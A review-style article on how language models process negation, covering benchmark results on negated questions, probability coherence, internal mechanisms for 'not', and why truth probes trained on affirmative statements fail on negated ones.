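Twenty-nine models received 14,320 prompts built from 15 templates, 11 with valid inferences and 4 with invalid ones. A typical valid item states that Savir is probably going to be at a party and asks whether Savir might be there. An invalid one asks whether it is certain that Savir will be there. The models mostly had to answer without reasoning first, so the results probably understate what the stronger ones can do. Only nine models scored above 50% both on questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and on those whose correct answer is "No".

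On average, the models did better on negated questions with a prefix ("incorrect" or "invalid") than on those with "not" ("not correct" or "not valid"), and in these four the gap was especially wide:

| Model | Accuracy, prefix | Accuracy, "not" | "Yes" answers, prefix | "Yes" answers, "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 18.1% | 56.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
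| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |

An accuracy of 20.8% is far below guessing, so Opus 4.7 was not simply confused. Its two figures for "not" questions are enough to work out what it did, assuming equal numbers of questions per template. Let v be the share of valid inferences to which it answered "Yes", and u the share of invalid ones. The correct answer to a "not" question is "No" for a valid inference and "Yes" for an invalid one, so

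(11v + 4u)/15 = 0.664 and (11(1 − v) + 4u)/15 = 0.208.

The solution is v ≈ 0.81 and u ≈ 0.26. On plain questions, Opus 4.7 answered "Yes" to 89% of valid inferences and 13% of invalid ones. It therefore treated "Is it not correct that…?" much like "Is it correct that…?", as an English speaker often would. Scoring its answers by that reading raises its accuracy from 21% to 79%, about the same as with the prefixes.

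Gemma 4 31B shows the same pattern with another phrase. It correctly answered essentially every question worded with "valid" or "invalid", but only half of those worded with "Does it follow that…?" or "Does it not follow that…?". Getting the plain questions right and the negated ones wrong is what we would expect if "not" had no effect on its answers to these questions.

This objection explains much of the gap between "not" and the prefixes in the strongest models, but it doesn't explain every failure. "Is it false that…?" doesn't sound like a request for agreement, yet average accuracy across the 29 models was 58.4% with this wording and 71.0% with "Is it true that…?". Models also failed on questions without any negation. In one template, Savir and Ashwin will probably both be at the party. In 66% of cases, GPT-5.4-mini accepted that Ashwin will probably be there, but it accepted the same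 conclusion about Savir, whose name comes first, in only 23%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the inference from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably A and B" in 96% of cases when A and B concerned two people at one party, but in only 56% when one person "will attend the event" and "will give a presentation". Hasan and colleagues treat these as two wordings of the same invalid inference. But if the presentation is part of the event, anyone who gives it also attends, so the conjunction is exactly as probable as the presentation and the inference is valid. Sonnet's lower score may therefore reflect sensible background knowledge rather than faulty reasoning.

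Another way to separate misreading from inability is to tell the model what "not" means. *Not What You Meant* did this with four formal definitions of negation, using sets of rules written in ordinary language. Two frontier models scored 100% on the main test. OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly perfect, although it fell to 81% on items whose correct answer under one definition was "undefined". The strongest open model scored between 59% and 74%, depending on the definition, and the weakest between 31% and 67%. Reordering the rules makes no logical difference, but all the open models were sensitive to it on more than half of the shuffled versions. The best models can therefore apply a clearly defined negation, at least in problems of this size.

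### Whether stated probabilities fit together

Li and colleagues tested models' stated probabilities on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. In 100 items, the model had to say whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it had to say whether passages from medical research support a "yes", a "no" or neither. For each label X, the model gave the probability that the label is X, that it is not X, and that it is one of the other two. Finally, the model said which label applies.

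They compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, taking Qwen's probabilities both from the first token of its answer and from the numbers it wrote down. The 480 pairs of a statement and its negation gave these results:

| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average violation of P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with a violation above 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
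| Both probabilities above 0.5 | 31 pairs | 4 pairs | 47 pairs |
| Both probabilities below 0.5 | 1 pair | 196 pairs | 10 pairs |

Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs with the first-token method, but in only 2% with the other method. The written probabilities were usually more consistent with each other than Jev's, but when they were inconsistent, the errors were often large.

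The word "not" wasn't the main source of the violations for Jev or for Qwen's first-token probabilities. Since exactly one of three labels applies, the probability of "the label is X" must average 1/3 across the three labels, and that of "the label is not X" must average 2/3. Jev's average was 0.007 too high for the negated statements and 0.047 too high for the plain ones, so the plain statements caused most of the excess in the sums. The same error made its probabilities for the three labels add up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's first-token probabilities were too low by 0.169 for "not X" and by 0.232 for "either Y or Z", which contains no negation. Only Qwen's written probabilities had an excess that came mainly from the negated statements.

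Jev followed the complement rule for negation fairly well but violated the disjunction rule more clearly. Because Y and Z can't both apply, the probability of "either Y or Z" should equal the sum of their separate probabilities, but Jev's was 0.137 lower on average.

Jev's violations were also largest where it was least certain. They averaged 0.142 when its probability for the plain statement was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when that probability was close to 0 or 1. Qwen's first-token violations stayed near 0.3 at every level of confidence, but Qwen was run with extended reasoning turned off, so this result can't be generalized to all language models. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its complement added up to almost exactly 1.

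Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models on forecasts of stock returns. They split the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form, one question at a time. One model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to "a small fall or a small rise", which should be the sum of the first two, 0.7833. They measured incoherence by the guaranteed profit, per unit of total stake, that a trader could make by betting at the model's probabilities. This equals the smallest d such that changing each probability by at most d makes the whole set coherent.

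The average d ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with an average squared error between 0.197 and 0.216 for all 15 models. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence got worse when Andrews and Sarkar added questions that linked two stocks or several days. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold, so a low score may hold only for one kind of prompt.

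### Paraphrases without negation

If irrelevant details can change a model's answers, rewording the question may too. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using factual and mathematical questions. They generated several paraphrases of each question, discarded any that shared too many words with the original, and used two automatic checks to confirm that the meaning was the same. They also turned off random sampling so that differences in the answers would come from the wording.

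Overall accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points, even though many individual answers changed. For example, GPT-3.5 answered 80.6% of one set of school mathematics problems correctly in their original wording, and 82.1% when Faghih and colleagues took its most frequent answer across all wordings. The two answers differed on 12.7% of the problems, but some changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the effects nearly cancelled out. Across all models and question sets, up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases received conflicting answers.

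The 47% is at the high end, and requiring agreement across many wordings inflates it, as it does in the five-question families. Imperfect paraphrases also inflate it. Human annotators judged that 92 to 98% of a sample of paraphrases asked exactly the same thing as the original. If 5% of paraphrases change the meaning, a set of five has a 23% chance of containing at least one that does. On the factual questions, switching between a wrong answer and declining to answer also counts as a conflict, although this is hardly a contradiction.

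## How a model computes "not", and why it still completes sentences wrongly

The oldest evidence that language models overlook "not" comes from sentence completions. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) tested BERT and other early models on sentences with a blank to fill. BERT-large gave "fly" a probability of about 61% in "Birds can ___" and about 74% in "Birds cannot ___". Its top completion for "A beagle is not a type of ___" was "dog".

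They then added negation to sentences about roughly 43,000 facts and compared how each model ranked the possible words for the blank with and without "not". For BERT-large, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.89 in six of the eight sets of facts. The correlation could be high because most words are implausible in either sentence, so they also compared sentences without "not" about different people, such as where Einstein was born and where Newton was born. In most sets those rankings were less alike, so adding "not" changed the predictions less than changing the name did.

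Kassner and Schütze concluded that pre-training largely fails to teach models what negation means, but they found that BERT can learn it from labels. A version trained on artificial sentences like "x is good" and "x is not bad" filled only 20% of the blanks in unseen sentences correctly, but after fine-tuning on true/false judgments it classified every unseen sentence correctly. The fill-in-the-blank test is a little unfair, as they note, because a model has to fill the blank even if it has no good candidate.

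Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, took this objection further. People do write "birds cannot fly", for example about ostriches, but hardly anyone writes "birds cannot breastfeed", although it is true. They therefore supplied a context: "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to ___." The model itself had suggested the verb for a printer called Jessica. The best model, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, repeated the excluded verb in about 8% of cases, compared with 52% when the first sentence said that the person did the activity often. When the second sentence was about someone who, unlike the first person, does like the activity, the model repeated the verb in over 85% of cases, so it wasn't just avoiding repetition.

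Models often produce the wrong word after "not", as the old finding showed, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that "not" has no effect on them.

### Accuracy and sensitivity

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured these two things separately in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They worded each of 162 questions in four ways, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. One pair is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each prompt has one designated correct answer, "frog" for the first and "dog" for the second.

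A model first gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If one token's logit is higher than another's by d, its probability is e^d times as high. Suppose a model produces these logits:

| Prompt | "frog" | "dog" | Lead of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… is indeed an amphibian is a" | 12 | 7 | −5 |
| "… is not an amphibian is a" | 10 | 9 | −1 |

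Positive accuracy is the share of "indeed" prompts on which "frog" is more likely than "dog", and negative accuracy is the share of "not" prompts on which "dog" is more likely than "frog". This model gets the positive prompt right and the negative one wrong. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which the lead of "dog" is larger with "not" than with "indeed". Here the lead rises from −5 to −1, so the pair counts towards sensitivity. The odds in favour of "frog" drop from about 148 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1, which still leaves "frog" more likely than "dog".

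Zhou and colleagues tested six base models with around 7 billion parameters. The last column gives negative accuracy after an intervention described below. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Sensitivity | Negative accuracy, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
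| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

So "not" almost always moves the logits in the right direction, but the right answer gets the higher logit only about half the time. The choice of answer words doesn't explain this. When Zhou and colleagues averaged over several correct answers per prompt, negative accuracy was still only 53 to 64%, while sensitivity was 97 to 99%.

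Sensitivity is a lenient measure, though, because a shift of 0.1 counts as much as a shift of 4. The positive prompt also contains "indeed", so some of the shift may come from that word instead of "not".

The training history of OLMo 2 suggests that a negative accuracy near 50% is not the result of guessing. The model's negative accuracy fell sharply early in training and then recovered. A model that guessed would have stayed near 50%, so the drop points to a systematic preference for the answer that fits the sentence without "not". Sensitivity was already present at an early stage.

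### From "not" to the answer

Attention in each layer consists of several heads, each with its own weights for how much information to take from every earlier token. By disabling attention in some layers and reading activations in others, Zhou and colleagues traced the following steps in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers:

1. In the early layers, attention copies information about "not" to the end of the negated phrase, here "amphibian". By layer 4, a linear classifier can tell almost perfectly from the activation there whether the phrase is negated.
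2. Around layer 14, attention carries information about the negated phrase to the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms. Disabling attention in these layers makes negative accuracy drop sharply.
3. Roughly between layers 17 and 25, the small neural networks that follow attention raise the logits of suitable answers.

The middle step could work in two ways. Under suppression, the model raises the logits of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. Under construction, it forms a representation of "not an amphibian" that itself favours, say, mammals. To distinguish them, Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion step to an intermediate result and lists the tokens it favours. The middle attention layers favoured "solid" for "not a gas", "inland" for "not located near the ocean", and "America" for "not in Asia".

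In more than 80% of the examples, a second language model found words related to the negated concept ("not Y") among the ten most favoured tokens in at least one layer. It found words related to Y itself among the most disfavoured tokens in just over 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models both construct a representation of "not Y" and suppress Y, but rely more on construction.

The two percentages probably exaggerate the difference, because many more words are incompatible with "gas" than are related to it, and an example counted if a single word fitted in any of nine layers. The evidence for the last step is also fairly weak. They examined about 20 examples by hand and found components with a readable function in 8. One such component, for a list of operating systems that are not open source, favoured "Windows" and ".exe".

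A study of a much smaller model, GPT-2 Small, provides some support. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, 2026) used 12,000 pairs of plain and negated sentences and found that removing certain attention heads made the model less sensitive to negation.

### Switching off late attention

If the middle layers handle "not" properly, something later must raise the probability of "frog". Zhou and colleagues tested this by letting the last token of the prompt attend only to itself and the first token, from a chosen layer to the end of the model. This is a fairly mild intervention, because those two tokens already receive 64 to 80% of the attention weight. Negative accuracy rose to between 64 and 69%, while positive accuracy changed little.

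So some heads in the second half of the model retrieve words associated with "amphibian" whether or not it is negated. Kassner and Schütze found a similar effect in BERT. When they put "Talk?" in front of "Birds can ___", BERT-large filled the blank with "talk".

But late attention explains only some of the errors. The intervention cut them by 38% in Mistral and by 18% in Qwen2.5, with the other models in between. These figures slightly overstate the effect, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts they report results on. Even with the intervention, the models completed about a third of the negated prompts wrongly, so either the middle layers often fail to produce a strong enough alternative, or the association with "frog" also reaches the output some other way.

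### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

The benchmark in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* contains 105,048 pairs of questions or incomplete sentences. The researchers tested newer models, which had also been post-trained, on the 52,743 pairs in its test set. The pairs cover factual knowledge, logical reasoning and pictures, and the negated versions use "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". A typical pair is "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Any city except Madrid would correctly answer the second question.

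The study counted only cases where the model had answered the plain question correctly. The share of these cases in which the model wrongly repeated that answer to the negated question ranged from 37% for Gemma 3-27B to 71% for Llama 3.1-8B. It was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the answer did change, it was nearly always of the right type, such as another city.

Models generally repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. This is odd if a model uses its knowledge of the answer to decide what to exclude, since greater confidence that Madrid is the capital should make Madrid easier to avoid. Models also tended to favour one answer for each type of negated question. When that was the answer they were supposed to avoid, they repeated it more often in 42 of 44 combinations of model and question set.

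The question may be unfair. The instructions for checking the questions specified "grammaticality, not naturalness or pragmatic plausibility", and hardly anyone would ask what is *not* the capital of Spain. A reader might reasonably assume a slip and answer "Madrid". This could also explain the effect of confidence, because a reader who knows the answer well has more reason to think the "not" is a mistake.

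The favourite answers are harder to explain this way, because someone who assumes a slip would do so whether the answer is Madrid or Paris. But the favourite answers may be the ones the model is most confident about, so this doesn't settle the matter.

The prompts of Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence. "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:" is a normal thing to write, yet base models still preferred the wrong answer about half the time, so the failure is real in those models. The evidence is weaker for the strongest models, which reliably reverse their yes/no verdicts when a single "not" is added to an ordinary question. Some of their repeated answers probably come from interpreting a strange question charitably. "Name a city that is not the capital of Spain" would be a fairer test, because it makes clear that any such city will do.

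### A shared signal for "not"

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* first looked at cases in which the model gave a suitable alternative. Most of the results are for Gemma 3-12B. Information about "not" travels first to the words that specify the type of answer ("the capital of"), mainly in layers 8 to 11. It then travels from those and other words to the last token in layers 22 to 25. The direct route from "not" to the last token has almost no effect.

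The researchers then subtracted the last token's activation for the plain question from its activation for the negated one to get the change that negation causes. These changes pointed in much the same direction across questions. At layer 22, their average cosine similarity to the mean change was 0.853, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The researchers call this mean change the negation signal.

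Subtracting the signal from the activation for a negated question brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. So the signal does affect the output, at least in this model. The results elsewhere were mixed, as a comparison at one fixed layer per model makes clear:

| Model | Original answer, signal intact | Original answer, signal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-12B | 4.6% | 41.8% |
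| Gemma 3-4B | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.1% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.6% | 19.7% |

Llama's preferences shifted more at an earlier layer, so the fixed layer was not the most responsive one for every model. Still, a single shared direction seems to matter much more in Gemma than in the other two families.

Because the signal is so similar for all questions, it can't specify which alternative to give. Later layers have to produce one, and in Gemma 3-12B they do so through three changes:

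- Heads that normally fetch the original answer take less information from "Spain". In one of them, the share of attention on such words fell from 36% to 9%.
- Other heads take more information from "the capital of", which favours cities in general.
- Certain neurons, which are single units in the small neural networks, favour particular cities such as Paris.

To check that these components matter, the researchers reset five heads and 256 neurons to the values they had for the plain question. This undid about 35% of the change in preference between the two answers, compared with 2% for randomly chosen components.

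Much of the neurons' effect is suppression, although they supposedly promote an alternative. When the researchers doubled the neurons' response to negation, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.3 and that of the alternative fell by 1.1, so the alternative gained only relative to the original answer.

### Failures and a training remedy

The same changes occur when the model wrongly repeats its answer, but they are weaker. In the head mentioned above, attention to words like "Spain" fell only to 17% when the model failed. Removing what five such heads took from these words and doubling the neurons' response corrected about 42% of the failures in Gemma 3-12B, and between 33 and 46% in the other three models. This is good evidence that a correction exists but is too weak.

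The reason it is too weak is less clear. The researchers found no support for the obvious explanation, that the heads retrieve the original answer more strongly in the cases that fail. Three models showed no such difference, and in the fourth the heads retrieved the answer less strongly in those cases. The link between confidence and repetition therefore remains a correlation.

They nonetheless based a training method on it, which makes larger corrections where the model was more confident. Suppose the plain question gives "Madrid" a logit of 10 and "Paris" 6, and the negated question gives them 8 and 7. Negation has changed the logits by −2 and +1. The method multiplies these changes by a factor β, which makes the logits 10 − 2β and 6 + β, and picks the smallest β for which "Paris" leads by 4, as "Madrid" did originally. Solving 6 + β − (10 − 2β) = 4 gives a β of about 2.7. The model is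 then trained to produce these adjusted logits for the negated question, while a penalty keeps its answers to plain questions the same.

After this training, Gemma 3-12B changed its answer in 96.6% of cases, up from 58.1%, on the kind of questions used for training, and in 85.0%, up from 46.9%, on other kinds. Its average score on general benchmarks hardly changed. Two simpler methods that penalized the original answer made the model change its answer even more often, but around half of the new answers were of the wrong type. Training on specific alternatives kept the type right but made the model repeat the same few answers.

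One result casts doubt on the size of the improvement. The researchers split the questions by whether the correct answer was also the model's top answer under negation. The trained model changed its answer in 40.2% of cases when the two matched and 67.1% when they differed. An overall rate can't be higher than the rates in both groups, so these figures don't fit the overall rates of 85.0% and 96.6% unless the two analyses used different questions or weights.

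### Comparing the two accounts

The two studies agree that "not" first affects the words near it, and that its effect then reaches the last token in the middle layers. Both also find that models make the excluded answer less likely and alternatives more likely. They disagree about which of these two changes matters more and about why models still complete sentences wrongly.

The prompts may explain much of the first disagreement. "Not a gas" has natural opposites, "solid" and "liquid", which a model can represent directly. "Not the capital of Spain" has no opposite, so a model can only avoid Madrid and pick some other city, as the newer study describes. Construction is more useful for the first kind of phrase and suppression for the second, and one model could easily do both.

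The studies also examined different models. Zhou and colleagues traced the steps in base versions of Llama and Mistral, while the detailed results in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* mainly concern a post-trained Gemma model.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to separate late heads that override a working mechanism, while the newer study attributes them to weakness in the mechanism itself. Both could be describing the same thing. A head that keeps retrieving "Madrid" because its attention to "Spain" has not fallen enough would look like a separate shortcut in an experiment that switched it off.

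But some evidence counts against a purely late-attention explanation. In Gemma 3-12B, removing what the five heads took from words like "Spain" corrected only 5% of the failures, while strengthening the neurons corrected 41%. Zhou and colleagues disabled all late attention, not just five heads, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Running both interventions on the same model and prompts would help decide between the explanations.

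### When "not" should make no difference

On all of these prompts, a model could do fairly well by changing its answer whenever the prompt contains "not". A model that represents what sentences state has to apply the negation only to the statement it denies. "John did not visit PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false but leaves open whether John visited PlaceB.

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, built a test around this. The model reads one or three assumptions and a claim, and answers that the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. Let p be +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one, and let m be 1 if the assumption and the claim describe the same event and 0 otherwise. The correct answer then depends on

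r = m × p(assumption) × p(claim),

where +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means undetermined. If both sentences are negated, the product is +1 again, so the claim is true.

Three of the seven models tested could do the task, including Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, which were studied in detail. Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B answered "true" to nearly everything. When there were three assumptions, adding or removing "not" in the assumption that matched the claim changed Qwen's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in one of the other assumptions.

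To test whether the model computes event matching (m) separately from relative polarity (the product of the two polarities, which shows whether they agree), they searched for a small set of directions in the activations for each. They then replaced the part of an activation along those directions with the corresponding part from another prompt. If the directions carry the quantity being tested, the answer should change exactly as the formula predicts. When they made the replacement at the end of the claim, the answer changed as predicted in 88 to 91% of cases for event matching and in over 99% for relative polarity.

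The most informative experiment replaced one or both of the two parts in a prompt where no event matched, so the correct answer was "cannot be determined". Replacing only one part produced the predicted "true" or "false" in at most 12.5% of cases. Replacing both did so in 92 to 98% of cases for Qwen and 63 to 92% for Phi. This is fairly strong evidence that the two parts work together.

It is less clear what the polarity directions represent. When the events match, equal polarity always means "true" and opposite polarity always means "false", so the directions might just carry the answer. Doan and colleagues also took polarity from prompts without a matching event and inserted it into prompts with one. When both prompts had the same relative polarity, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did in fewer than 14% of cases. So the model doesn't seem to have a general code for whether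 two sentences have the same polarity, or at least this method didn't find one.

Whatever they represent, the directions don't depend on the word "not". Doan and colleagues found the directions using only "did not", yet the same directions worked almost as well for "never", "it is not the case that" and "failed to", which contains no negating word. But the sentences were all very simple, and the formula doesn't cover cases such as "No one visited PlaceA", which rules out a visit by John without mentioning him.

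### Scoring a partial response to "not"

A consistency test should report how far the model's probabilities move between prompts, as well as whether its answers are right. In the frog example, the model chose "frog" for both prompts, but its probability for "frog", counting only the two candidate answers, was 0.993 with "indeed" and 0.731 with "not". A model that ignored negation might have given 0.993 both times. A test that records only the chosen word would give these two models the same score, although "not" had a large effect on one and none on the other.

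A model that completes a negated sentence wrongly may therefore still have registered the negation, without this determining the output. But registering "not" takes much less than getting the truth value right. In Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier can detect the negation at the word "amphibian" by layer 4, ten layers before the attention that carries it to the answer. At that point the activation distinguishes negated phrases from plain ones, which is a difference in polarity, not truth. A truth probe has to separate polarity from truth, because negating a false statement makes it true.

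## Why truth probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones

Nearly all the training statements for one of the best-known truth probes were affirmative, so the probe could learn to classify them without separating polarity from truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built it in 2023 from about 6,000 labelled statements on six topics, such as "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (false). According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), the probe was a neural network with three small hidden layers. Azaria and Mitchell trained a separate version for each of five layers in two language models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. They trained each version on five topics and tested it on the sixth, where it classified statements fairly well. This suggested that the models store truth in a similar form for different subjects.

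Testing a probe on new topics doesn't test how it handles negation if all the statements are still affirmative. For an affirmative statement, "this is true" and "this would be true without any 'not'" always have the same answer, so a probe could learn either one and pass the test.

### Accuracy below guessing

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probe for LLaMA 30b, a model with 60 layers, and tested it on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They trained ten probes for each layer and topic and kept the most accurate one. These probes had learned only from the original statements on the other topics. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts:

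| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 74.2 | 43.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 76.6 | 46.0 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 72.2 | 55.5 |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would give 50%, and five of the six results are below that.

A probe that ignored "not" completely would get a negated statement wrong whenever it got the original right, so 81% accuracy on the facts would become about 19% on their negations. The actual figure of 37% is between 19% and the 50% expected from guessing, but this doesn't show that the probe partly accounts for "not", because accuracy depends on the threshold between true and false. If "not" shifts all the scores in one direction, the probe labels most negated statements the same way, and its accuracy moves towards 50% even if it scores every false statement above every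 true one. Later studies avoid this problem by calculating an AUROC for the negated statements alone, or by first subtracting the average activation of each set of statements.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative versions of the test statements, and negated statements from the other topic, to the training data. Accuracy on negated statements was still only 53 to 63%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere. However, they added few negated statements. For the test on negated facts, the training data contained 550 of them and roughly 16,000 statements from the original sets, so a probe could classify nearly all of its training examples correctly without taking "not" into account.

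### Statements paired with their opposites

Marks and Tegmark studied the problem with paired datasets. In the first pair, one dataset contains statements like "The city of Baghdad is in China", and the other contains the same statements with "not" inserted. A second pair does the same with translations of Spanish words. A third pair compares numbers using "larger than" in one dataset and "smaller than" in the other, so the statements are opposites without any "not".

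Plots of LLaMA-2-13B's activations along the directions in which they vary most showed true statements about cities separating from false ones, both for affirmative statements and for negated ones. In early layers, the two sets separated along the same line but in opposite directions, so true affirmative statements were on the same side as false negated ones. In later layers the two directions of separation were at right angles, and later still they pointed the same way.

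Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like "close association", for example that Paris and France go together. A close association means that a statement about cities is true if it is affirmative and false if it is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements may therefore pick up association, especially if association is more salient than truth. When the training set combines affirmative and negated statements, association gives the right answer only half the time, so the probe has to use a different feature.

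Training on both plain and negated statements improved the probes, but most of the gain came from negated translations, so the probes might simply have learned to handle "not". The number comparisons are better evidence because they don't contain "not". A probe trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements generalized better than one trained on "larger than" alone. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, the probe trained on both judged over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Training on opposites therefore seems to cancel several kinds of misleading features, perhaps including whether the first number is larger.

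Text probability may also be the feature that misleads probes, since likely text is often false when it contains "not". To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes worked on plain translations, where probability and truth correlate at 0.95, but did worse than guessing on some datasets where the correlation is negative. So the models represent something about truth beyond plausibility, and training on opposites helps a probe find it.

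### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, put the problem into an equation. They recorded activations in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B for statements on six topics, each in an affirmative and a negated version, and approximated every activation as

activation = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector μ is the average activation for one topic and polarity, so it accounts for the subject matter and the presence of "not". The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both polarities. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, does so only for affirmative statements, and points the opposite way for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares, which makes the right-hand side fit the real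 activations as closely as possible.

The equation explains why a probe can fail. After we subtract μ, an affirmative statement has the activation τ(t_G + t_P). The true ones are on average at t_G + t_P and the false ones at the opposite point, so a probe that subtracts one average from the other points along t_G + t_P. A negated statement has the activation τ(t_G − t_P). Its score on this probe is

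(t_G + t_P) · τ(t_G − t_P) = τ(g² − h²),

where g is the length of t_G and h is the length of t_P. The two mixed terms cancel, so this holds whether or not the directions are at right angles. If h is greater than g, true negated statements get negative scores and false ones get positive scores.

Suppose t_G is (2, 0) and t_P is (0, 3). The probe trained on affirmative statements is then (2, 3):

| Statement | τ | p | Activation minus μ | Score on t_G + t_P | Score on t_G |
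|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | +1 | +1 | (2, 3) | 13 | 4 |
| "Paris is in Japan" | −1 | +1 | (−2, −3) | −13 | −4 |
| "Paris is not in Japan" | +1 | −1 | (2, −3) | −5 | 4 |
| "Paris is not in France" | −1 | −1 | (−2, 3) | 5 | −4 |

The probe has an AUROC of 1 on the affirmative statements and 0 on the negated ones. With a threshold of 0, it accepts both statements about France and rejects both about Japan, so it also fails the negation consistency test. The general direction classifies all four statements correctly.

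If we swap the lengths, so that g is 3 and h is 2, the affirmative scores are still 13 and −13, but the true negated statement now scores 5 and the false one −5. The order is correct, but the gap is smaller than for affirmative statements, so noise in real activations would cause more mistakes on negated statements. If the lengths are equal, both negated statements score 0 and the probe cannot separate them.

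A better fitting method wouldn't solve this. When p is always +1, τ and τ·p are equal for every training statement, so the labels can't show which of the two directions should get the weight. Logistic regression may produce a somewhat different mixture from the one above, but it lacks the same information.

Bürger and colleagues tested the two directions on topics they had not used to estimate them. The general direction, t_G, was highly accurate for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, was accurate for affirmative statements, but its accuracy was near zero for negated ones. They also averaged the activations for each topic to isolate the variation related to truth. A single direction explained about 60% of this variation when they used only affirmative statements. When they included negated statements, the two leading directions explained more than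 60% and had cosine similarities of 0.87 and 0.93 with t_G and t_P.

### A check on a small model

If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the cosine similarity between the affirmative truth direction (t_G + t_P) and the negated one (t_G − t_P) is

(g² − h²) / (g² + h²).

The cosine between the truth directions for plain and negated statements is −1 when only t_P is present, 0 when t_P and t_G have equal lengths, and 1 when only t_G is present. Marks and Tegmark saw these three arrangements (opposite, at right angles and aligned) in successive layers. A gradual change in the relative lengths of t_P and t_G would be enough to produce all three.

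*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) covers 14 small models, but its results on polarity come from one, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each fact appeared in four versions, which were true or false and affirmative or negated. At a layer halfway through the model, a probe fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, fitted to both kinds, reached 0.954 on the negated statements. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415.

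Putting −0.415 into the formula gives h²/g² = 1.415/0.585, or about 2.4, so t_P would be about 1.6 times as long as t_G, and the equation predicts the observed reversal. This is not a fully independent test, because a negative cosine already means that the affirmative probe ranks negated statements backwards on average. The AUROC of 0.079 means that the reversal also holds for nearly all pairs of individual statements.

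Another of Vicidomini's results is a better check. The method takes each pair of a true and a false statement, subtracts one activation from the other, and finds the dominant direction of these differences. According to the equation, when the method is given a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs without polarity labels, it should find the longer of t_P and t_G. The direction it found had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and 0.157 with t_G, which is consistent with the estimate that t_P is longer.

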